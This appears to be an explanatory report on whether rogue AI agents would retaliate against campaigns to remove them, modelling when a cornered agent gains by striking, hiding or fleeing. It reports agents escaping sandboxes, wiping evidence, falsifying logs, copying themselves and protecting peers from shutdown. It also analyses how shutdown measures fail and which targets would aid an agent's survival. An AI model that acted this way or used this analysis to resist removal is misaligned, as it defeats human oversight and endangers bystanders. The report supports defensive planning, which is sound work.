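# Would rogue AI agents retaliate against a campaign to remove them?

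## What a takedown involves and what counts as retaliation

A rogue AI agent is an AI system that acts over many steps, against the wishes of its developer or operator, on computers they do not control. A takedown is a coordinated effort to remove such agents by ending their processes, accounts, payments or hosting, or by deleting copies of the models they run on. Planners have to estimate beforehand how likely the agents are to respond by attacking the defenders or bystanders such as hospitals and power companies, and how much harm such an attack could do. Police forces and armies make similar estimates before they move against an armed group, but they can draw on a long record of past cases, while there is almost no such record for AI agents. As of early December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed a case of agents attacking anyone to stop their own removal, so estimates have to rely on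 theory, analogy with human groups and the behaviour of agents that met lesser obstacles.

### What an agent needs in order to run

An agent consists of a model and a program, often called a scaffold. The model is a large file of weights, the numbers that training produces. The scaffold passes instructions to the model and turns its answers into actions, such as running a command or opening a web page. Almost any computer can run the scaffold, but the most capable models need racks of specialised chips.

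A rogue agent can therefore run in two ways. It can query a model that someone else hosts, using a stolen or purchased account, in which case the host can stop it by cancelling the account. Or it can run its own copy of the weights, which requires hardware and either the money to rent it or the access to steal it. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from new technology, described the second route to the Associated Press (Ortutay, 2026, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*). In his scenario, the agent arranges to run on an outside cloud provider, whose paying customers may not know it is there, and then spreads by hacking more machines or getting hold of money such as Bitcoin.

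John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Ortutay that this picture is "completely unrealistic", because the strongest models need massive data centers and few facilities in the world could host them. That constraint is serious but looser than it sounds, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one, as Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*. The places that could host an escaped system are therefore smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than the places that could have built it. Weaker models need even less computing power. Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) describes tests by Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai, in which 11 of 32 models copied themselves when given prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed". Some of the models Pan's group studied had only 14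 billion parameters. These tests help show whether an agent can spread when a person prompts it to, but they are weaker evidence of how dangerous it would be under pressure, since a model small enough to hide on ordinary machines is probably also less able to damage a power grid.

### Which kinds of rogue activity have happened

News coverage in 2026 used "rogue" and "escaped" for very different events. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, separates breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Breaking in is gaining unauthorised access to someone else's system, by technical means or trickery, as human criminals do every day. An agent breaks out when it gets past the limits of the environment its developer put it in, such as a test setup that should have had no route to the internet. In a full escape, the agent keeps running where its developer can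 no longer switch it off. In insider infiltration, the organisation has let the system in and relies on it, and the danger is what *I'm Sorry Dave*, a 2025 paper on personnel security, calls "a trusted AI insider causing harm to achieve its goals".

In October 2026, Sourbut judged that breaking in and breaking out had already happened, and that full escape and infiltration "remain hypothetical but perhaps nearby". In the best-known case of the first two, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In one of the other cases, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos model had created fake profiles, attacked service providers and wiped the evidence (Fortune, 2026).

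Several specialists object to calling any of this rogue. Vishal Misra of Columbia University told Ortutay that the OpenAI agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" inside badly secured sandboxes, and Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne blamed the Hugging Face break-in on negligence. *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories* (Miner, 2026) likewise traces three of the year's four kinds of "escape" headline to weak infrastructure and the fourth to a controlled study. Even if these objections are right, a takedown still carries a risk of harm. An agent that harms people while carrying out an assigned task can also harm them because removal would interrupt that task, even if it has no agenda of its own.

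In late 2026, the closest thing to a population of AI agents at large was criminal. In October, Fadilpašić (2026), in *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, reported a malicious agent that looked for exposed language models to hijack and recruited other agents into a cryptomining operation, which uses other people's computers to earn digital currency. If a person directs such an operation, that person also decides whether to retaliate, so past botnet takedowns are a better guide than any theory about AI. Forecasts were more alarming than these cases. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. In November, *Sovereign Agents: The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, drew attention.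 According to Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026), it focuses more on agents that never stop than on agents that misbehave on one task.

No full escape is known, but that is only moderate evidence that none has occurred. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has fallen behind what models can do.

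### The range of takedowns

Most takedowns would look like ordinary incident response. Companies cancel the agent's accounts and access keys, victims wipe and rebuild infected machines, payment firms freeze its funds, and hosting firms switch off its servers. Colgan and colleagues list the measures US authorities could take against an out-of-control system in order of escalation, with the least precise and most costly last.

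| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The system conceals what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| Voluntary disconnection, cancelled credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds accounts or keys that no human knows about |
| Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies already run on hardware the developer does not control |
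| Shutdown of the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| Compelled disconnection from the network | Transit providers, internet exchanges, colocation operators | One missed path is enough, and the legal powers are untested or ill-suited |
| Disconnection from the power grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent moves to hardware abroad |

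Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could both quickly and lawfully cut the power, the step people most often imagine. Officials would first have to find the hardware. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues also assume that the agent cannot quickly set itself up elsewhere. Cutting the power is unlikely to work at all against an agent that can copy itself faster than officials can issue an order.

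In Colgan and colleagues' illustrative case, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased machines. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, while feeding the firm falsified logs. By the time anyone considers a takedown, the agent already has the access it would need to hurt people. Colgan and colleagues add that a capable system could prevent a shutdown order by persuading, deceiving or coercing the officials responsible. Coercing them would mean threatening reprisal before the takedown starts, though this is so far only hypothetical.

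Some measures go beyond the ladder and are meant for an AI that has spread around the world and threatens catastrophe. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) put this sort of emergency to a simulated National Security Council in *Infinite Potential*. Vermeer's paper for the research organisation RAND, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), examined three options that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice.

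The first is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear warhead detonated in space sends out a burst of energy that induces high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. The field peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across an antenna one centimetre long and perhaps destroy the small components attached to it. Buildings weaken the field considerably. Metal siding without windows cuts it tenfold, and data centers may be better shielded than most structures. Each detonation produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake the detonations for a first strike and respond with nuclear strikes of their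 own. The pulse might also do more harm to human society than to an AI with shielded machines or backups. Vermeer concludes that it may not be a viable option, and that defenders who can identify specific targets would do better to cut the power to them.

Governments could try to shut down the internet in three ways. They could force the largest network operators to withdraw the routes they announce to one another, which would make most of the internet unreachable, but many of those operators are outside the United States. They could disable the root of the domain name system, the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. This would be easier, since nine of the 12 organisations that run the root servers have their headquarters in the United States. But stored copies of the directory would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses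 directly. Governments could also physically disconnect the internet, which would involve more than 1,000 exchange points and some 600 submarine cables in service or planned. Vermeer finds the first two methods technically conceivable but very hard, and physical disconnection likely infeasible. At best, any of these methods would contain the AI, and people would still have to eradicate it without the internet to coordinate their work.

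The last option is AI built to fight AI. One version, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would copy itself from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue system needs. Another, hunter/killer AI, would track down the rogue system and delete it. Vermeer considers such tools more likely to work than the pulse or the shutdown, but highly speculative. A hunter/killer AI independent enough to beat an unconstrained opponent might itself escape human control. But it could use whole data centers, while the rogue system would have to run on whatever hardware it could find.

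He concludes overall that existing technical tools probably would not reliably defeat an AI that had already spread globally, and that planning with partners in advance, and above all prevention, matter more. The paper sets aside attempts to "deter, coerce, or persuade" a rogue AI, though he grants that these are likely critical parts of any full strategy. Its verdicts therefore cover whether each method would work and what damage the method itself would cause, but not how the AI might retaliate against the people using it. Discussing retaliation requires some separate terms.

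### Retaliation and the alternatives to it

Retaliation is any harmful act that agents take against defenders or third parties in response to a takedown. What defenders can do about it depends on its purpose. Suppose a few thousand agents run on rented servers in several countries, and a group of cloud companies begins to close the agents' accounts.

A deterrent reprisal is harm that the agents do or threaten in order to make the defenders stop a takedown or hold back from the next one. For example, the agents might disable a hospital's booking system and threaten to attack a water utility next unless the takedown stops. A reprisal like this needs to come with a message, or at least the agents must be obviously responsible, because defenders who don't connect the damage with the takedown have no reason to stop.

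A last-resort strike is harm that agents do because every other option seems almost certain to end in their removal. For example, agents with one cluster of servers left might black out the district where the defenders work, on the small chance that the confusion will delay the takedown. The strike may come without warning, and an agent that would never have considered it a week earlier may choose it once its other options have run out.

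Revenge is harm done for its own sake, without expecting it to help the agent survive or achieve any other goal. For example, the last remaining agent might erase the files of the security firm that found it, seconds before its own deletion and with no copy left to benefit. Revenge and a failed last-resort strike can look identical from outside, so investigators would need the agent's logs or recorded reasoning to tell them apart.

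Agents under pressure can do things other than attack, some of which take much less effort. Flight means copying their weights to servers in a country whose companies have not joined the takedown. Hiding means stopping all activity and leaving a dormant copy under an inconspicuous file name. Reconstitution means rebuilding access, copies or communication after the takedown without attacking the defenders in response. For example, the survivors might open new accounts a month later and find one another again. Surrender would mean stopping work and disclosing where any remaining copies are.

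In practice, flight can be hard to distinguish from retaliation. A fleeing agent may seize a hospital's server only because it has spare capacity, and patients may suffer as a result. The agent is still fleeing, even though it hurts people. A defender should include such injuries in the harm expected from the takedown but should not treat them as a threat, because a concession would not prevent the next such seizure.

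### Deterrence, credible commitment and assurance

Deterrence means preventing an act by making the other side expect to lose more than it gains. In a simple model, a takedown is worth *B* to the defender, a reprisal would do *H* in damage, and the defender thinks that going ahead raises the chance of a reprisal by *p*. The threat of reprisal works when *p* × *H* is greater than *B*. For example, a takedown that would prevent $100 million of damage stops being worthwhile if it raises the chance of a $1 billion reprisal by more than 10 percentage points. The agents must also still be able to retaliate after the defender's first attack, an ability strategists call second-strike capability. Defenders can also deter agents with threats, provided the agents still have something to lose.

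A credible commitment is a threat or promise that others believe will be carried out even when doing so no longer benefits whoever made it. A threat of reprisal may protect the agents before a takedown, but once the takedown has gone ahead, carrying out the threat cannot undo the removals and may only show the defenders where the surviving agents are. A defender who sees this may dismiss the threat as a bluff. The agents could respond by giving up the later decision, for example by using a program that releases stolen records automatically unless an agent resets a timer every day. They might also follow through to build a reputation for carrying out threats, if they expect more takedowns. Promises have the same weakness, since a defender who offers to keep an archived copy of an agent that surrenders can delete it the following week.

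People tend to forget that half of a threat is assurance, a believable promise that an opponent who complies will be spared the threatened harm. A bank robber surrounded by police has little reason to release the hostages if he expects to be shot either way, and a more frightening show of force will not change that. States that use conditional repression apply the same logic, rewarding restraint by making the severity of a crackdown depend on how violent the target is. A takedown meant to delete every copy provides no such assurance, because agents face deletion whether or not they attack.

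## Judging whether a cornered agent would gain by striking

The lack of assurance removes one reason for restraint, but agents would not necessarily gain by attacking. An attack takes time and computing power, and it can show the defenders where the remaining agents are. Whether it is worthwhile depends mainly on whether an agent is more likely to survive by attacking or by doing something else, usually hiding.

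### The decision rule

Let *V* be the value the agent places on surviving, *s* its chance of survival if it strikes, *h* its chance if it hides, and *C* the cost of striking. The agent gains by striking when

*s* × *V* − *C* > *h* × *V*

The cost includes the servers and stolen access that the attack uses up, and any damage to other things the agent's goals require.

If an agent values survival at 100, a 30% chance of surviving by hiding is worth 30, and a 5% chance of surviving by striking is worth at most 5. The agent therefore hides, even if striking has no downside. If the campaign then finds most of the hiding places, the chance of surviving by hiding might fall to 2%. Striking is no better than it was, but the agent now prefers it unless its downsides amount to more than 3.

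| Situation | Value of the best alternative | Value of striking, before costs | When a strike pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has many hiding places | 30 | 5 | Never |
| The takedown has closed most of them | 2 | 5 | If it costs less than 3 |
| The hiding places are closed, and a deadly strike would harden the response | 2 | 1 | Never |
| The hiding places are closed, but the agent can flee abroad | 10 | 5 | Never |

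Even a desperate agent gains by striking only if the strike raises its chance of survival. Mass killing may well lower that chance. Officials who would hesitate to cut power to a whole district over some hacked companies would hesitate much less after a hundred deaths, and governments that had stayed out of the takedown might join it. Attacking the system that defenders use to locate agents could improve the agent's chances more, without killing anyone.

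The agent acts on its own estimates, which may be wrong. If it thinks striking gives it a 5% chance of survival when the true figure is 1%, it will attack in vain, and its victims will suffer the same harm. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein gives several reasons to expect bad estimates on both sides. Nobody has fought such a conflict before, benchmark scores do not translate into odds of victory, and AI systems often behave unpredictably in situations unlike their training. A planner therefore has to estimate both the agent's chances and what the agent is likely to believe about them.

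The rule also assumes that the agent is indifferent to risk, so that a 5% chance of 100 is worth 5 to it. Training can change this. Researchers trained models such as GPT-4o on examples of people choosing a 50% chance of $100 over a guaranteed $50, and Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that this gave a model a high tolerance for risk. An agent like that might strike even when, by the rule, it would do better to hide.

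### How a takedown changes the calculation over time

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out a similar rule for an agent that runs for many time steps. The agent earns one unit of reward per step. In each step, there is a probability *q* that humans shut it down for good. It values a reward one step later at a fraction *γ* of a reward now, so an agent with *γ* close to 1 is patient. If it never fights, its expected total is 1/(1 − *γ*(1 − *q*)). If it fights at once, it pays a cost *C* and then collects *γ*/(1 − *γ*), with no further risk of shutdown. Fighting pays when *C* is below

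*C\** = *γ*/(1 − *γ*) − 1/(1 − *γ*(1 − *q*))

For a patient agent (*γ* = 0.99) with a 1% risk of shutdown per step, the threshold is 99 − 50.25, or 48.75, so it would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to remove that risk. A less patient agent (*γ* = 0.9) with a 10% risk per step would give up only 3.74 steps' worth. A short-sighted agent (*γ* = 0.5) would not fight even if the risk were 50% per step and it had to give up no reward to fight.

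These results lean towards conflict because they assume that the agent's attack always succeeds and that the agent can avoid shutdown only by fighting. Saklakov concludes that almost any misaligned agent would have an incentive to fight, relying on theorems by Turner and colleagues about agents that avoid shutdown. But an agent can also avoid shutdown by copying itself abroad or going dormant.

To relax the first assumption, suppose the attack succeeds with probability *s* and failure means removal. The patient agent then gains from fighting only if 99 × *s* exceeds 50.25, which requires a chance of success above 51%, even if it loses nothing by fighting. Now suppose a takedown raises its risk of removal from 1% to 50% per step. Staying put is then worth only about 2, so the agent gains from any attack with a better than 2% chance of success. An unlikely attack that made no sense before the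 takedown becomes the agent's best option during it, provided that the agent really has nowhere to hide.

### Gambling for resurrection

Human leaders sometimes face a similar choice. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, analysed a head of state who knows more than the public about a foreign war. The public cannot easily judge the leader's decisions, so it judges the result and removes leaders who lose. The prospect of removal discourages reckless wars, but it also gives a leader who is losing a reason to keep fighting. A modest defeat would remove the leader from office, a disastrous one could do the leader little further harm, and only an unlikely victory would prevent removal. The country suffers the harm from the extra fighting, while the leader gets most of the benefit if the gamble succeeds.

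*War and Punishment* (Goemans 2000) argues that leaders who expect prison, exile or death after even a moderate defeat have the most reason to fight on for a result that would keep them in power, while others can lose narrowly and retire. Goemans uses this difference to help explain why the First World War lasted so long. Prorok, in a doctoral dissertation at the University of Maryland, extended the argument to leaders whom their own side or their opponents hold responsible for the war. Prorok expects such leaders to be less willing to make concessions, and their wars to be more likely to end in either total defeat or major victory.

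A takedown that aims to delete every copy puts agents in the position of a leader who expects to die after any defeat. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of surviving in hiding. Attacking might have a 95% chance of enraging the defenders and a 5% chance of confusing them long enough for the agent to escape. The enraged response would be terrible for everyone else, but the agent can lose at most its 2% chance of survival.

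The comparison has limits, because leaders who gamble for resurrection are usually continuing a war with an army already in the field. A hidden agent that earns money or answers emails would have to start a new conflict, perhaps without any prepared means of attack. The analogy is closer for agents that are already hacking utilities or extorting companies when the takedown begins, since they may continue or escalate those attacks.

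### Striking before the takedown

An agent that expects a takedown may gain by attacking first. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling studied how two sides that would both prefer peace could end up fighting because each fears that the other is about to attack. In one example, a householder with a gun meets an armed burglar at night. Both might be happy for the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other might, and because he thinks the other thinks he might. Schelling examined whether such fears could multiply a small initial risk of attack between rational players.

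Suppose an undiscovered agent has a 90% chance of surviving if no takedown comes and a 2% chance if one does, and that it values striking first, with the downsides counted, as much as a 40% chance of survival. If the probability of a takedown is *q*, waiting is worth 90 − 88*q* on the same scale, so the agent should wait as long as *q* is below about 57%. If it then learns that the defenders are worried about a first strike and are bringing their plans forward, its estimate of *q* might rise from 45% to 60%, and it would attack because of the defenders' precaution, even though nothing else had changed.

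Saklakov describes the same trap as a game with two outcomes. Humans and AI can coexist if the AI would lose by fighting and both sides know it. If humans are certain to attack, the AI may fight immediately, since it has no peaceful future to protect. Goldstein adds that shifts in power make early attacks more likely. A declining side may attack while it still can, and its rival may anticipate this and strike first. He cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an example of acting before an opponent grows stronger.

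During a takedown, agents lose the access they would need for an attack as victims rebuild their machines and change their passwords. An agent inside a water company's network may be able to cause harm on Monday but not on Friday, which gives it a reason to attack early. Over years, the balance would shift the other way, as improving AI weakened humans' relative position.

But a first strike is useful only if it weakens the other side's attack. Nuclear strategists worried about surprise attack because one side might destroy the other's bombers on the ground. Disabling a hospital doesn't stop a cloud company from cancelling an agent's accounts. If striking first were worth 5 instead of 40 in the example above, the agent should wait until it thinks a takedown is more than about 97% likely. Early strikes are therefore a serious concern mainly when the agents can reach something the takedown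 depends on, such as the defenders' communications or the systems that track infected machines.

### How the agent's goal matters

This section has so far treated survival as what an agent would gain by striking. Few agents are likely to value survival for its own sake, and the Human Progress essay *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* contrasts real systems with fictional ones that have a humanlike drive to survive. But an agent can still resist removal because it has to keep running to achieve another goal, and that goal affects the kind of strike it might choose.

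An agent that has to finish a task may have little use for hiding, since a dormant copy does no work. An agent three hours from finishing a job due tonight gains nothing from a 30% chance of surviving until next year, but it gains a lot from a blackout that delays its removal until morning. This makes task-driven agents more likely to strike early than the simple example suggests, but their motive also disappears when the task ends. Present systems resemble this type more than any other. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, a 2026 podcast episode about work by the evaluator METR, traces the motive to training that rewards models for solving problems, or seeming to solve them, by any means available. The Hugging Face break-in fits this pattern, since the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward told Scientific American that the agent was cheating at an assigned job.

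An agent that aims to change the world in some lasting way has more reason to be patient. It loses little by hiding for a year if it can resume later, and a premature attack could ruin its plans. If other agents share its aim, however, it might give up its own survival to protect them. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* notes that an agent which maximises some outcome has reason to seek control over almost any resource, which brings it into conflict with everyone else who needs those resources, but it questions whether weaker kinds of goal-directedness have the same consequence. An agent that aims to destroy could gain from an attack even with no chance of survival, because harm is part of its goal. It would have had a reason to attack even if no one had tried to remove it.

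An agent that earns money would usually lose by attacking. If it loses servers, it can pay to rent more, but harming the public attracts investigators and makes payment firms less willing to handle its transactions. An agent whose income already comes from extortion is an exception, because it has the tools for an attack and may be able to demand payment to stop.

Nobody knows how common each goal would be among rogue agents. The *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional forecast, describes about 100,000 of them by November 2026, of which 70% earn money, 20% wage cyberwarfare, 7% have miscellaneous goals and 3% are destructive. That population has not appeared, and the percentages are guesses, but the reasoning behind them is still useful. Money-making agents are numerous in the scenario because people give them starting funds and they spend their earnings on more copies. Destructive agents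 remain rare because defenders hunt them first. If real defenders did the same, repeated takedowns would tend to leave behind the agents that hide well and cause little visible harm. Even so, 3% of 100,000 is 3,000 destructive agents, so the danger should not be judged from the typical agent.

### When copies exist elsewhere

Unlike a person cornered by the police, an agent may have hundreds of copies with the same goals, and shutting down one may barely reduce the chance of achieving them. If every copy cares only about the shared goals, the population is not cornered until nearly all copies are in danger. Before then, a copy that attacked to save itself would do those goals more harm than good, because the resulting crackdown would endanger the others.

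A population's risk of elimination depends on whether its copies would fail together. Suppose 200 copies each have a 2% chance of surviving a takedown. If each copy's survival is independent of the others', the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. If they all run on one provider's servers and the same search will find either all of them or none, the chance is 2%. Each copy faces the same risk in both cases, but a last-resort strike makes sense for the population only in the second. The number of copies defenders have removed is therefore a poor measure of how desperate the rest are.

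Some copies might not accept their own end so calmly. A copy that has worked on something for weeks may hold information that no other copy has. Training might also produce an agent that protects its own running process, whatever happens to the others. Copies might also care about one another. Fortune (2026) reported on an experiment in which seven models acted to protect a peer AI from shutdown.

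When defenders cut the agents' communications, a copy may also wrongly conclude that it is the last one left and see no point in restraint. Such errors are more dangerous when there are many copies. If 1,000 isolated copies each have an independent 0.1% chance of deciding to strike, the chance that at least one does so is about 63%. Copies of the same model that see the same evidence may instead all decide alike, which would make errors less frequent but might lead to many attacks at once. In either case, some agents could strike even if the population would gain nothing by it.

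### Revenge and spiteful preferences

Revenge does not fit the rule as it stands, because harm to the defenders has no value in it except as a means to survive. Suppose an agent also places a value *R* on harming them. It then gains by striking when

*s* × *V* + *R* − *C* > *h* × *V*

In the last seconds before deletion, an agent may have no chance of survival whatever it does, and it has almost nothing left to lose by striking. Any positive value of *R* is then enough to make a strike worthwhile. Revenge is therefore most likely when a strike can no longer help the agent survive.

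The most detailed account of how an AI might acquire such a preference is *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how future AI could cause suffering. It defines a spiteful agent as one that is intrinsically motivated, at least in some conditions, to frustrate what others want. Vengefulness is spite toward those who seem to have wronged the agent or broken a rule, and does not include reprisals meant to deter.

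The Center on Long-Term Risk describes four ways in which training could select for spite:

- Spite can work as a commitment. Opponents who believe that an agent will fight at any cost give in to it more often, so training that pits agents against one another may reward the disposition.
- Harming others can directly improve an agent's score, for example when developers keep whichever agent does best relative to its rivals.
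- An agent trained to imitate people may copy their habit of retaliating when they gain nothing by it.
- A limited tendency to punish may generalise badly and become much broader or harsher than anything the training rewarded.

A repeated game can illustrate the last possibility. Suppose players cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever. If nobody betrays anyone during training, the punishment never happens, so training never corrects its severity, and the agent may first carry it out after release. People show a similar mismatch. Their taste for revenge may have evolved because it deterred attackers, but a review by Jackson and colleagues, cited by the group, found that people often take revenge in ways that make no sense as deterrence.

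For agents built on language models, imitation seems the most relevant of these routes, because the models learn from so much human writing in which people take revenge. Bad generalisation is also more plausible now than it was in 2023. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff (2025) found that training models only on unpopular aesthetic preferences could make them broadly misaligned. However, the experiment did not show vengefulness. The Center on Long-Term Risk's argument is about what training could produce, and the Center was still planning to develop tests for spite when it published its analysis.

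The group suggests judging agents on their absolute performance instead of their rank, replacing zero-sum games in training, rewarding agents for helping others and filtering vengeful examples out of the training data. It is not confident that these measures would work on a misaligned AI, and only developers can use them. A defender who meets a vengeful agent in a takedown can limit the harm by cutting its access before it recognises what is happening, but can offer little that would dissuade it.

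### Infrastructure or people as targets

An agent that strikes to survive has to avoid destroying what keeps it running, including electricity, computers, usually a network, and the people who maintain them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) treats this dependence as one of two kinds of leverage that humans have over AI. The other is the harm they can do to it. In the paper's model, an AI is fully productive only if humans keep a large enough share of resources to sustain their labour, institutions and infrastructure. Below that share, the AI's output falls to a fraction *θ* of its full level, where *θ* is zero for an AI that depends completely on humans and one for an AI that does not need them. Robots that could run the whole supply chain for computing would bring *θ* close to one.

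No rogue agent in 2026 could come close to operating for years without human labour. Over a few hours, though, it may need very little from people, since servers keep running unattended. Dependence on human labour therefore strongly restrains an agent with long-term plans, but only weakly restrains one that expects to be deleted within hours.

Whether an attack on infrastructure would hurt the agent itself depends on how the agent runs. An agent that queries a model hosted by someone else stops working when its connection fails, so it has a strong reason not to attack the internet. One that has its own copy of the weights can run without a connection for a while, but an outage would cut it off from its other copies and from new servers. Attacking the power grid would hurt an agent less if its servers are in another region or have backup generators. The targets most useful for an agent's survival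 are narrow, such as the defenders' email, the logs they use to trace intrusions or the power supply to their building. Even a narrow attack can kill people if a hospital shares the target's substation or network.

Killing people directly is usually a worse way to survive. Other staff can replace the defenders who die, and the deaths would harden the response. Goldstein points out that biological and chemical weapons may have no effect on AI systems, which removes one danger that deters human attackers. But an epidemic takes weeks to spread, while most account cancellations and server shutdowns take hours or days. Mass killing would suit an agent trying to outlast a takedown much less than one that wants destruction or revenge, or one powerful enough to defeat humanity.

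Defenders also cannot count on the customs that sometimes limit wars between people. Schelling argued that enemies keep wars limited by recognising obvious stopping places, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Goldstein applies this to AI and finds that many of these stopping places are missing. Two countries can spare each other's cities because both have cities, but AI systems may have no civilians or territory to protect. In his example, a limited war is worth 0.4 to each side and a total war 0.1, yet either side will choose total war if it expects the other to. A rogue agent that spares hospitals will probably do so because attacking them does not help it or because its training makes it unwilling, not because it expects the defenders to show restraint in return.

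### Who argues that rogue AIs would or would not fight back

Few authors have argued directly about whether AIs would fight back against removal. Most of those who have write about systems that could challenge a state or all of humanity, so their arguments apply only partly to a few thousand agents on rented servers.

Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, comes closest to addressing the question. He argues that an advanced AI could come to see humans as a threat to its existence and deliberately try to eliminate them. Efforts to control it might then cause the catastrophe they were meant to prevent. On this view, an AI could attack without hatred or a badly specified goal, because each side would be vulnerable to the other and neither could safely wait.

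The best argument that a cornered agent would gain by striking comes from Goldstein's bargaining model. In the model, war is a lottery over a pot of resources, and fighting destroys part of the pot. If an AI has a 50% chance of winning and the fighting would destroy 20% of the pot, war is worth 0.4 of the pot to it, and it should accept any peaceful deal worth more. Because war destroys resources, there is normally some deal that both sides prefer. Fighting breaks out when they disagree about the odds or cannot trust each other to keep a bargain. Goldstein expects both problems to be unusually bad between humans and AIs. For example, an AI that accepted an off-switch as part of a bargain would be less able to enforce the rest of it. A deal is even harder to reach when a takedown is meant to delete every copy, because the defenders offer the AI nothing, so even a tiny chance of winning is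 better for it than peace. Simulations described by Lawfare, in which models facing replacement turned to blackmail, add some support.

Brennan-Marquez argues that power-seeking rivals, whether species or human groups, often settle into arrangements that are not catastrophic, and that there is no reason to expect AI to be a complete exception. According to Mohseni, Barnett (2024) makes the related argument that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* guesses that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion, but still puts the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50%.

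These arguments are strongest when the two sides could leave each other alone. During a takedown, the defenders are trying to delete the agents, and that danger could motivate an attack even if people had nothing the agents needed. The post that prompted the reply contains this point, in a question about why an AI would leave "clever antagonists at your rear".

The better argument against a strike is that a capable agent would seldom need one. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* recounts an exercise in Washington in which the players, among them AI researchers and former government officials, responded to a rogue AI by unplugging all the servers internationally. This took a few months, during which the AI, which was very capable, hid itself on a few computers, and the players concluded that they had lost. Since people imagined the AI's moves, the exercise is evidence of what specialists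 consider plausible, not of what an AI would do. Goldstein's lottery leaves out hiding, since his AI must either fight or accept a deal. Whether an agent would gain by striking therefore depends largely on how well it can hide. Weaker agents with only a few copies on known servers may have neither a good hiding place nor the means to mount a useful attack.

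## Testing whether a threat of reprisal would be believed

Agents that cannot hide might still protect themselves by making the defenders afraid to start a takedown. A threat takes much less effort than an attack, and if it works, the agents don't have to carry it out. Whether it works depends on what the defenders believe, which may have little to do with what the agents would do. A secret route into a power company could let agents cause a blackout, but it wouldn't deter defenders who didn't know about it. Agents with no such access might stop a takedown by bluffing. A planner therefore has to estimate both how likely a reprisal is and how likely a threat is to change the defenders' plans.

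### What the defenders weigh

Defenders hold back only if *p* × *H*, the added chance of a reprisal times its damage, exceeds *B*, the benefit of removing the agents. Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, measures the deterrent value of a threat by the probability of punishment after a provocation minus the probability of the same punishment without one. If agents have a 30% chance of attacking a hospital during a takedown and a 25% chance without one, the takedown adds only 5 percentage points. If the attack would do $1 billion in damage, the takedown adds $50 million in expected damage, so it should go ahead if its benefit is $100 million.

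The effect of a threat also depends on whose losses the decision-maker considers. A cloud company might save $2 million by clearing agents off its servers, while the reprisal would hit a city's water supply. If the company considers only its own losses, the threat will barely affect its decision. A government that considers the city's losses might order the company to wait. Threats against the public therefore put more pressure on governments than on the companies that do most of the removal.

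A threat has to pass six tests before it can do its work.

| Test | What the defenders have to believe | How a rogue agent's threat might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Known capability | The agents can do the damage | Nobody has seen them reach anything important |
| Survival | The means to do it will outlast the takedown | Every copy runs on one provider's servers |
| Communication | A particular action will trigger the reprisal | The message sets no clear limit |
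| Identifiable sender | The threat comes from the agents that hold the access | Anyone could have written it |
| Commitment | The agents will carry it out even when that no longer benefits them | The survivors would do better to hide |
| Assurance | The agents will refrain if the defenders hold back | The agents have been attacking hospitals for weeks |

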